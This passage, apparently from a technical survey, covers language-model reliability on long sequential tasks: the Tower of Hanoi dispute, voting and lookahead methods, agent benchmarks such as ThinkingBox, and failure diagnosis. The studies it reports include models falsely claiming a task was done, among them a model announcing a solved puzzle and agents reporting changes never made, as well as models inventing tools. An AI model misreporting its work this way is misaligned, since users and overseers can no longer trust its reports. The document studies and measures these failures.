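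Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions, each with the list written out after every swap, to see whether training would improve accuracy. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to 10 swaps, but by only 0.9 points on those needing more than 20. They take this as support for a limit built into the model's architecture. They also say that one small model and 5,000 examples aren't enough to tell whether the cause is the architecture or too little training data, which leaves the central claim unproven.

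In another experiment, reducing Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon almost unchanged. Its chains averaged about 1,400 tokens, so nearly all of them still fit in the smaller window. The result shows that window size wasn't the problem, but it doesn't show that attention was.

The researchers list several other reasons for caution. They capped visible output at 8,192 tokens and didn't record how often the cap cut off a chain, so some failures on the deepest puzzles may have come from running out of tokens. They ran OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' horizons are lower bounds. The horizons also depend on the wording of the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps to 22) but solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% to 28.3%), which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

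### Thirty steps or two thousand

GPT-5's 2,176 steps and a limit of 31 can't both describe what transformers in general can do. The need to search for steps probably doesn't explain the gap, although Sinha and colleagues told the model what to do at every step and the swap puzzles require it to find the steps. The search is easy, because repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order for the target always reaches the target by a shortest route. GPT-4o's horizon also hardly changed when Guo and colleagues ran tasks that required no search. It was 21 steps for following the rules of a simple state machine, 24 for chains of arithmetic, 23 for logic circuits and 19 for tracing Python programs.

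The size of the state doesn't explain the gap either. The state machine had at most 16 states, so a model needed to write only one label per step, much as a running sum needs only one number. Yet the horizon was no longer than on the list task, where rewriting 16 items 30 times means copying 480 items.

Newer models did somewhat better on the swap puzzles, but not by enough to explain the gap between the two studies. GPT-4o is from 2024, while Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and still had a horizon of only 27 steps. The most direct comparison is DeepSeek-R1, because it appears in both studies. It added more than 100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, but its horizon on the swap puzzles was 29 steps. Under the formula, these results correspond to error rates of about 0.2% and 2.4% per step. The error rate of the same architecture can therefore differ tenfold depending on the task and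 how researchers test it, so a horizon of 19 to 31 steps can't be a fixed property of the architecture.

The need to do steps in order may account for much of the difference. A model can regroup a sum and check it in parts, but it has to follow a state machine or a series of swaps from beginning to end. The bin log is closer to the swaps, because its lines also have to be applied in order. GPT-5's 2,176 additions therefore probably overstate how reliable a chain would be with stock records.

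### Newer models and the limits that remain

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested three 2026 models on tasks whose steps also have to be done in order. The models followed chains in which each item points to the next, applied streams of updates, and ran a small state machine. Dai and Fan reached no limit in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. The other two failed at 299 links and 276 updates. These runs are roughly ten times as long as the horizons in Guo and colleagues' study, which used similar tasks, so a ceiling of about 30 steps no longer describes current models.

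Models can still fail when each step contains a lot of work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did without tools on Koplow and colleagues' largest logic puzzles. Current models are also poor at counting. Dai and Fan showed 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. The median model stopped getting the exact number at about 50 items, and the best at 627. Among the 77 models that could be compared with reasoning on and off, the median change in this limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

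Dai and Fan attribute the contrast to what a chain of thought can record. A model following a chain of pointers can write down the current item and find it again in the input. A model counting a row of identical letters can write "30 so far", but nothing in the row shows which letter was the thirtieth. Stock logs usually don't have this problem because their lines have numbers or dates.

A tool solves the counting problem only if it receives the data intact. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string into a tool call, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. An agent that has to type the string into its program can therefore get a wrong answer even when the program counts correctly.

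## The dispute over Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely at Tower of Hanoi and three similar puzzles once the puzzles get large enough. Critics soon replied that the same models could write a short program to solve much larger puzzles, and the two sides disagreed about what the failure meant. Later researchers solved Tower of Hanoi with many small calls to a model and no code interpreter.

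### The puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. So if the shortest solution for one stack takes M moves, a stack with one more disk takes 2M + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

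Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust by changing each puzzle's size. Their rules fit in a prompt, and software can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg. | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space. Checkers only go forward, into the space or over one checker of the other colour. | (n + 1)² − 1 |
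| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor can be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. | 11 for three pairs, then roughly in proportion to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving one top block at a time. | Roughly in proportion to n |

### What Apple found

The main comparison set two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek-R1, against their counterparts without built-in reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A solution counted if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

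On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. These models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less close to the point of collapse, although most of their token budget was unused. This drop in reasoning length was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

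In one sample from a different test, *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B with thinking off failed to solve Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were legal, but the 23rd put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. The model continued generating moves, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had reached the third peg.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which surprised them because following a method should take much less work than finding one. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous procedure, so providing it added nothing. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, and the procedure again hardly helped.

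Their evidence also includes failures on puzzles with short solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It could make an illegal move there as early as the fourth move. On Tower of Hanoi, it made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. A model that applied a sound method and occasionally slipped should get about equally far in both. The researchers conclude that these models don't apply a method consistently, and suspect that success depends on how many examples of a puzzle were in the training data.

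The Checker Jumping test is weaker evidence than it first appears because the model still had to find the moves. The prompt gave it a search procedure, which tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends, and writing out that search can take far more steps than the solution itself. The Tower of Hanoi procedure does specify every move, but it is recursive, so the model has to keep track of many unfinished subtasks at once.

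### The critics' replies

Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its several objections concerned output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write, and Apple had originally tested up to 20 disks. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

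A second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, but Apple had marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles. Lawsen says the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, which may give the models too much credit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) found in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that o4-mini without tools sometimes called solvable versions "logically impossible", so a model that gives this answer hasn't necessarily worked out that it is true.

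Khan and colleagues also argue that small errors could explain the collapse. With 13 disks, a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of finishing without a mistake. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success if accuracy per move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which corresponds to about one mistake in 150 moves. At that rate, it would solve 81% with five disks, 43% with seven and 3% with nine. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the error rate per move is constant.

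Lawsen's best-known argument came from asking for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 each had to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen gives no success rates and says there were too few trials for a firm statistical result.

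### Apple's answers and a replication

Shojaee and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS. In a revised version, they removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Neither change affected their main findings, because most models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs and Tower of Hanoi with eight or nine disks.

They also point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. An illegal move that early can't result from running out of space or cutting a list short. It also comes sooner than a constant error rate would predict. At one error per 150 moves, the first error in a failed run would typically come around move 80 or 90. A small, constant error rate can therefore explain the shape of the collapse, but probably not all of the failures.

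The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, to test whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. The model then failed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness wasn't the cause. But the most likely token can also be wrong, and such mistakes still accumulate.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument about output limits by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position the model had reached in the last one. In 10 trials at each size, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the output wasn't the main problem. The researchers attribute the failures to the puzzle's complexity, but Gemini still had to get at least 255 moves right in a row, so the test doesn't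 rule out accumulated errors as the cause. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. Most of their moves were legal, but they often went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four when it was given only solvable puzzles. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the pattern repeats until everyone is across. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were the hardest, because very few sequences of crossings solve them. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two, which Apple had used for three pairs. The early failure at River Crossing was therefore a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of all reasoning models.

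### The same puzzles with tools

Giving a model a tool doesn't necessarily help if the model still has to choose every move. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had two models without built-in reasoning play Tower of Hanoi through tool calls. Software moved the disks, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position each time. The models failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and often got stuck in loops. The researchers didn't repeat the trials, so the exact sizes are unreliable. A plausible explanation for the result is that the models chose the wrong moves, which software that tracks the disks can't prevent. *LEAD* found that most of o4-mini's mistakes on this puzzle were of this kind, rather than errors in recording the new position.

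Writing a program helped more. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o and o4-mini both solved River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat when they could use Python. The models typically wrote a program that searched through the possible crossings. Without tools, o4-mini had failed at the same puzzle.

With 20 pairs and a boat for four, both models started with a faulty plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and gave an invalid solution. o4-mini first tested its plan in a simulation, which failed, and then switched to a plan that kept pairs together. Khan and colleagues present this puzzle as far harder than the ones the models had failed without tools. But Gemini solved a version with 100 pairs without code, so the five-pair puzzle is better evidence that Python helped. The paper describes individual conversations and gives no success rates.

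In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) reran all four of Apple's puzzles in three ways. The model either wrote a Python program for an interpreter to run, wrote a program and worked through it in text, or solved the puzzle over several calls, saving part of the answer and notes on the current position each time. With tools, reasoning models beat ordinary ones at every level of difficulty and solved River Crossing and Blocks World puzzles they had failed before. Some puzzles were still too hard for both kinds of model. The researchers kept Apple's boat sizes, which make River Crossing impossible with six or more pairs.

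### Whether a program shows the same ability

Shojaee and colleagues left out tools on purpose. They compare their test to a maths exam in which students integrate by hand so that the teacher, who already has the answer, can see whether they understand the method. Programs for these puzzles are also probably in the training data, so a model may recall one. Song and colleagues, who disagree with Apple's conclusions, describe Tower of Hanoi as a common exercise for beginning programmers. Lawsen replies that writing out thousands of moves tests "typing" rather than reasoning.

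The results fit neither view completely, because writing the program and carrying out the moves are separate abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both Apple and Lawsen tested, could write a program for 15 disks but couldn't reliably list the moves for eight. Shojaee and colleagues question whether a model that can't carry out steps reliably can be expected to write complex code, but it clearly can write a short, familiar program. That doesn't disprove Apple's narrower finding that the models couldn't follow a procedure for hundreds of steps. A better test of whether a model can devise a method would use unfamiliar rules, so that it couldn't recall either the moves or the program. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree, saying that tools become valuable when the code isn't already known.

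If someone only needs the right moves for a puzzle, a program is the obvious choice. But some long tasks have steps that ordinary code can't do, such as judging what each of 400 handwritten notes means. For those tasks, it matters whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

### A million moves, one call at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without an interpreter. Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a model for each of the 1,048,575 moves. A prompt contains only the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy:

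1. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move it to the next peg, going from the third peg back to the first.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model replies with its move and the new position, and software copies that position into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the run, so a long history can't cause errors and the model can't imitate its earlier mistakes. The strategy is also easier to follow than Apple's recursive procedure, because it depends only on the position and the last move.

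MAKER guards against errors by voting on every move. It collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the result for 20 disks if one reply in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues found for replies of normal length.

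| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER made no mistakes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost for s moves grows in proportion to s × ln(s). Asking for several moves per call would be much more expensive, because whole sequences would have to match, and the cost rises exponentially with their length.

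Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, after testing several models on a sample of moves. o3-mini made fewer mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models, by thousands of dollars. The run took more than three million calls. If every reply were 256 tokens, the length of one of the shortest, the output would total about 800 million tokens, while a program could print the same moves at almost no cost.

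To reduce shared mistakes, which voting can't correct, MAKER threw out any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model was confused. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read one list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom of a peg for the top disk, and moved the wrong disk.

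MAKER succeeds at carrying out a known method, but people had supplied the method and divided the task into steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide tasks into steps themselves. With enough votes, this version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit problems right.

The position also has to contain everything the next step needs. The current stock levels alone wouldn't be enough for the correction in the bin log.

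### Where voting fails

In March 2026, *LEAD* reported that the same approach stops working on larger Checker Jumping puzzles. The models again made one move per call, with the strategy in the prompt. On a few hard moves they were wrong more than half the time, and extra votes didn't help because the wrong replies tended to be the same.

The hard moves were mostly those that required copying a long row of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the wrong board. Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number.

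The remedy in *LEAD* is to have the model look ahead when replies disagree:

1. The model predicts the next move and board several times, in separate calls. If all the predictions agree, the software accepts them.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current board and sometimes from the one before.
3. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. The remaining sequences vote on the current move until one answer leads by three.

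Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard at the beginning of a reply can be easier in the middle of one. For GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour, 50% of replies were right when they began with that move, 74% when they began one move earlier, and 100% when they began two moves earlier.

The table shows how many of 50 runs solved the whole puzzle. Both models used low reasoning effort.

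| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
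| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15 or 17. If length were the main difficulty, its score would fall steadily, so the failures must come from particular boards.

Lookahead uses many tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini needed about 7 million tokens for 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. GPT-5.2 needed 43.5 million tokens with 17 checkers of each colour, partly because its replies agreed on a wrong move so often that the researchers increased the first round to 70 votes.

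*LEAD* suggests two simpler solutions that might work, but doesn't test either. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the shared mistakes. Numbering the checkers or the spaces on the board might also prevent many of the copying errors, with almost no extra work.

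## Finding where a run failed and which approach is at fault

The remedy in *LEAD* depended on knowing which moves the models got wrong, and neither a success rate nor a wrong answer is enough to show that. In the bin problem, the faulty chain and the faulty program gave the same wrong answer, but an interpreter would have prevented only the chain's mistake.

A developer can trace a failure in four steps:

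1. Grade the state that the run leaves behind, not the model's report of it.
2. Compare the trace with the correct sequence of states, and find the first place where they differ.
3. Correct that one state, let the run continue, and see whether it now succeeds.
4. Repeat the whole run from the same start, to see how often it fails and whether it always fails in the same place.

### Grading the final state

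An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it did the work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment for agents that change business records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to test 18 models on 507 tasks, such as updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to software, at five fictional companies. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records. Another model plays the customer or employee and reveals details such as a booking reference only if the agent asks. Software then compares the final database with the one correct result. For 30 of the tasks, a judge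 model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, such as whether it warned that a room preference isn't guaranteed.

The order of the tool calls doesn't affect the grade. Microsoft points out that an agent might read the support ticket first, or retry a failed lookup, and still complete the task. A test that required one sequence of calls would fail those runs.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many a looser check would have missed. In 85% of them, the agent ended with a message that signalled completion and asked no question. In 67%, it had also made at least one call that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no error, so a check for only these signs would have passed those runs. Of the failed runs, 78% left a wrong value in some database field, 43% made a database change that the task didn't call for, and 25% left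 out a required change.

Grading the final state also misses some failures. In 477 of the tasks, nobody checks the last message, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. It can also pass after breaking a rule on the way to the right result, such as by opening a file it had no reason to read. *Willful Disobedience*, which presents a tool for checking traces, lists unsafe tool use and violated instructions among the failures that outcome-only tests can miss.

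A chain-of-thought run has no database, so a grader should treat its answer as the final state and compare the whole answer, not just a total.

Some failures come from the test rather than the model. Two judge models reviewed 19,390 messages from ThinkingBox's simulated users and flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory claim, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. Li and colleagues also counted system errors as failed runs. A version of the benchmark described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports infrastructure failures separately, which is better for diagnosis because a server timeout isn't evidence about the model.

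### Finding the first divergence

Many structured tasks have rules exact enough for a program to compute the correct state after every step. The table compares these correct states with three faulty attempts at the bin problem from earlier sections: the chain that reused an old 5, the program that subtracted 3 at the end, and the agent that did not reset its variables before replaying the log. Each entry gives the units in A, B and C, and bold marks the first wrong state.

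| Step | Correct | Chain | Program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, with 15 received | 35, 5, 0 | 35, 5, 0 | 35, 5, 0 | 35, 5, 0 |
| Line 2 | 25, 15, 0 | 25, 15, 0 | 25, 15, 0 | 25, 15, 0 |
| Line 3 | 25, 10, 5 | 25, 10, 5 | 25, 10, 5 | 25, 10, 5 |
| Line 4: back to the start | 20, 5, 0 | 20, 5, 0 | **22, 10, 5** | **25, 10, 5** |
| Line 1, with 12 received | 32, 5, 0 | 32, 5, 0 | | 37, 10, 5 |
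| Line 2 | 22, 15, 0 | 22, 15, 0 | | 27, 20, 5 |
| Line 3 | 22, 13, 2 | **22, 10, 5** | | 27, 13, 12 |

The chain and the program end with the same figures, but the chain goes wrong on the last line of the replay, while the program never starts a replay. The agent made only one mistake, failing to reset the bins, but its last four states are all wrong because it then applied every line correctly to the wrong figures. Counting wrong states would therefore exaggerate its errors. Pai and Xian's comparison of MD5 traces, described earlier, used the same method.

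A trace can differ from this sequence without being wrong. An agent that reads the whole log first may use 12 from the beginning and so never reach 35, 5, 0. The comparison should use only states that every valid method passes through, which here are the starting levels and the three states of the replay. A chain may also omit part of its state, as "B holds 10 and C holds 5" omits A. Telling the model to list all three bins on every line would change the run the developer is trying to understand, whereas a program can print its variables after each line without affecting the result.

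*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called TRACE for tasks with too many valid routes to list. Software records every tool call, with its input and result, in an "evidence bank". A judge model then checks whether each of the agent's written thoughts follows from the evidence so far, which calls were needed for the answer, and whether the agent chose a sensible alternative when a tool failed. To test the judges, the researchers inserted faults into correct traces. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged whether a thought had support about 95.2% of the time with the evidence bank and 89.7% without it. Faults that researchers insert may be easier to spot than those that agents make themselves.

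The method can distinguish agents with similar scores. On a set of tasks involving images and tools, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had overall accuracy of 52% to 53%. When a tool was unavailable, o3-mini responded sensibly only about 63% of the time, compared with about 80% for the other two. But o3-mini made the fewest unsupported statements, so improving it would take different work from improving the others.

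A judge that checks for supporting evidence can still miss a bad translation. The faulty bin program did print 22 10 5, so its output supports the agent's final answer. To catch the error, the judge would have to detect that the program did not apply the rule about replaying the log. The correct sequence of states exposes the mistake immediately, so it is the better reference when a developer can produce it.

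When a run uses several agents, the first wrong state may be in the trace of a different agent from the one where the failure appeared. Microsoft Research, describing its diagnostic framework AgentRx, warns that agents can pass a failure along and hide its original cause.

### Correcting one state and rerunning

The first divergence may be a symptom of an earlier problem that the trace doesn't show. To check, the developer returns the run to that point, corrects the state and lets the model continue. For the faulty chain, the developer keeps the text up to the last line of the replay, adds that A is 2 above 20, and has the model finish. For an agent, the developer must also restore the database and any stored variables, or the new run will start with changes left over from the old one.

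A single success after the correction proves little, because the model might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The developer therefore needs a control, in which the model continues from the same point without the correction. If 19 of 20 corrected runs succeed but only 4 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the wrong state probably caused the failure. If 15 of the uncorrected runs succeed instead, the original mistake more likely happened by chance. If the corrected runs still fail, there is another fault.

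### Repeating the run

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task. The table shows how many of the 507 tasks each model passed every time, sometimes or never. The results for Qwen after training come from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*.

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed all 20 times | Passed 1 to 19 times | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
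| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 60.8% | 107 | 339 | 61 |

GPT-5.4 had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but there were far fewer tasks that it passed on every attempt. Recent models are also unreliable in this way, since the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, the same number as Opus 5.

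When a model never passes a task, the cause is probably something constant, such as a policy it misreads, a missing tool or a fault in the test, so more attempts or voting across attempts are unlikely to help. When it sometimes passes, the developer can compare a successful trace with a failed one and look for where they diverge, even without a reference program.

Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on other tasks of the same kind, using the pass-or-fail result as the reward. The number of tasks it passed every time nearly tripled, but the number it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do.

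Even 20 successes in a row don't rule out occasional failure. A model with an 86% chance of success on each attempt would have such a streak about one time in 20. Li and colleagues estimate the chance of 20 successes by raising each task's pass rate to the 20th power and averaging the results. A task passed 19 times out of 20 then counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, instead of zero. This gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%, although it passed only 25.2% of the tasks every time. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it passed every time, so that column appears to mix the two measures, and the counts in the table are safer to compare.

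### Whether the tools caused the failure

The first divergence locates a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model would have made the same mistake without tools. To investigate this, Zhang and colleagues described each failed agent run in their tool-use tax study in two ways. The first was a label from A to F for the visible symptom. The table gives each label's share of the failures on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

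| Label | Symptom | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under-computation | Too few successful tool steps to complete the calculation | 58.4% | 69.8% | 50.8% |
| B, tool-execution error | A call fails or returns invalid output | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| C, evidence drift | The model relies heavily on irrelevant sentences | 23.5% | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| D, integration failure | The last tool result is right but the final answer is wrong | 0.9% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
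| E, no successful output | No call returns a usable result | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| F, planning mismatch | The plan is coherent but wrong, although the evidence and tools are adequate | 16.3% | 8.9% | 10.8% |

B and E together made up no more than 3% of any model's failures. Each run gets only one label, chosen by a fixed order of priority, so a second fault can go unrecorded.

Li and colleagues labelled failures in a similar way, giving tool errors priority over other causes. They labelled an average of 79.9% of failures "tool usage", meaning the agent met an error, a failed precondition or an empty lookup and didn't recover. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 97.0%. A run with both an unresolved error and a wrong update counts only under tool usage, so these shares partly reflect this priority.

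For their second description, Zhang and colleagues looked at how the same model had done on the same problem with fewer parts of the agent. They attributed each failure to the earliest condition in which the model got the problem wrong.

| Model and task | Already wrong with a chain of thought | First wrong with the tool-style prompt | First wrong with the dummy tool | Wrong only with the working tool |
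|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 20.6% | 11.4% | 58.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 24.1% | 24.9% | 45.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 30.3% | 12.1% | 44.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 77.3% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Most of the agents' failures on GSM8K were on problems that the same model could solve with a chain of thought. On HotpotQA, most were on questions that the model also got wrong without tools. The symptom of a failure can therefore suggest the wrong cause. For example, Qwen3-4B had solved about 80% of its F problems with a chain of thought, even though label F looks like poor planning.

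The dummy tool itself causes some errors, so the numbers in the third column are too large. A developer can avoid this problem by running the task 20 times with working tools and 20 times without them. If chain-of-thought usually succeeds and the agent doesn't, the prompt, the calling protocol or the tool is probably at fault. If both go wrong on the same line, the model has probably misread the task, and changing the approach may not help.

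Zhang and colleagues also reran the agents with one suspected cause removed. When they took out the distracting sentences, label C disappeared, but Qwen3-4B's failures fell only from 1,198 to 1,188. The model now failed in other ways, mostly label A, so irrelevant evidence had caused few of the failures. When the calculator returned the correct answer to the whole problem, failures fell to 270, which suggests that calculation was a real cause. About 177 of the remaining failures had label D, compared with 11 before. Part of that rise is automatic, because a failure can count as D whenever the last tool result is right, and the result was now always right.

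### Invented and unsuitable tool calls

An agent without the tool it needs may make one up. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions written for 296 tools. The model could answer each question, such as one asking for the current time in a particular village, only with the matching tool. It had either no tools or one unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, so it should have replied that it couldn't answer. A judge model counted the replies in which the tested model invented a tool or used the unsuitable one.

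| Model | Failed with no tools | Failed with an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same model, trained to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same model, trained to reason before using tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
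| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Failures also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K problems, which involve no tools. They conclude that reasoning is the main factor, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The comparison in the second and third rows doesn't fully establish this, because the model that reasoned first also learned the training task much better (a score of 0.45 compared with 0.28) and may simply have changed more. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B, which leaves its weights unchanged, added only 11 or 12 failures out of 296 in each test.

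These are all small or medium-sized open models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B named a nonexistent tool in about 24% of its steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 0.3%. But those agents had suitable tools, so they had less need to invent one. A developer can check a current model by removing a tool the task needs and seeing whether the agent reports it missing.

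### Right answers with less reasoning

Tools can make answers more accurate while making the reasoning behind them less complete. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition maths problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They chose problems for which a judge model rated code as useful but not sufficient. Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. o4-mini gained the most, rising from 45.1% to 64.4%.

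The researchers then examined the reasoning in solutions with the right final answer. They measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and had GPT-5 choose between each model's solutions with and without Python. When GPT-5 was the model under test, Python raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 71.9%, but the share of missing steps also rose, from 38.8% to 43.8%. As the judge, GPT-5 chose its own solutions without Python 56% of the time. Typically, a model with Python tried many values in code and treated the pattern as proof. The difference between solutions with and without Python tended to grow with the number of tool calls.

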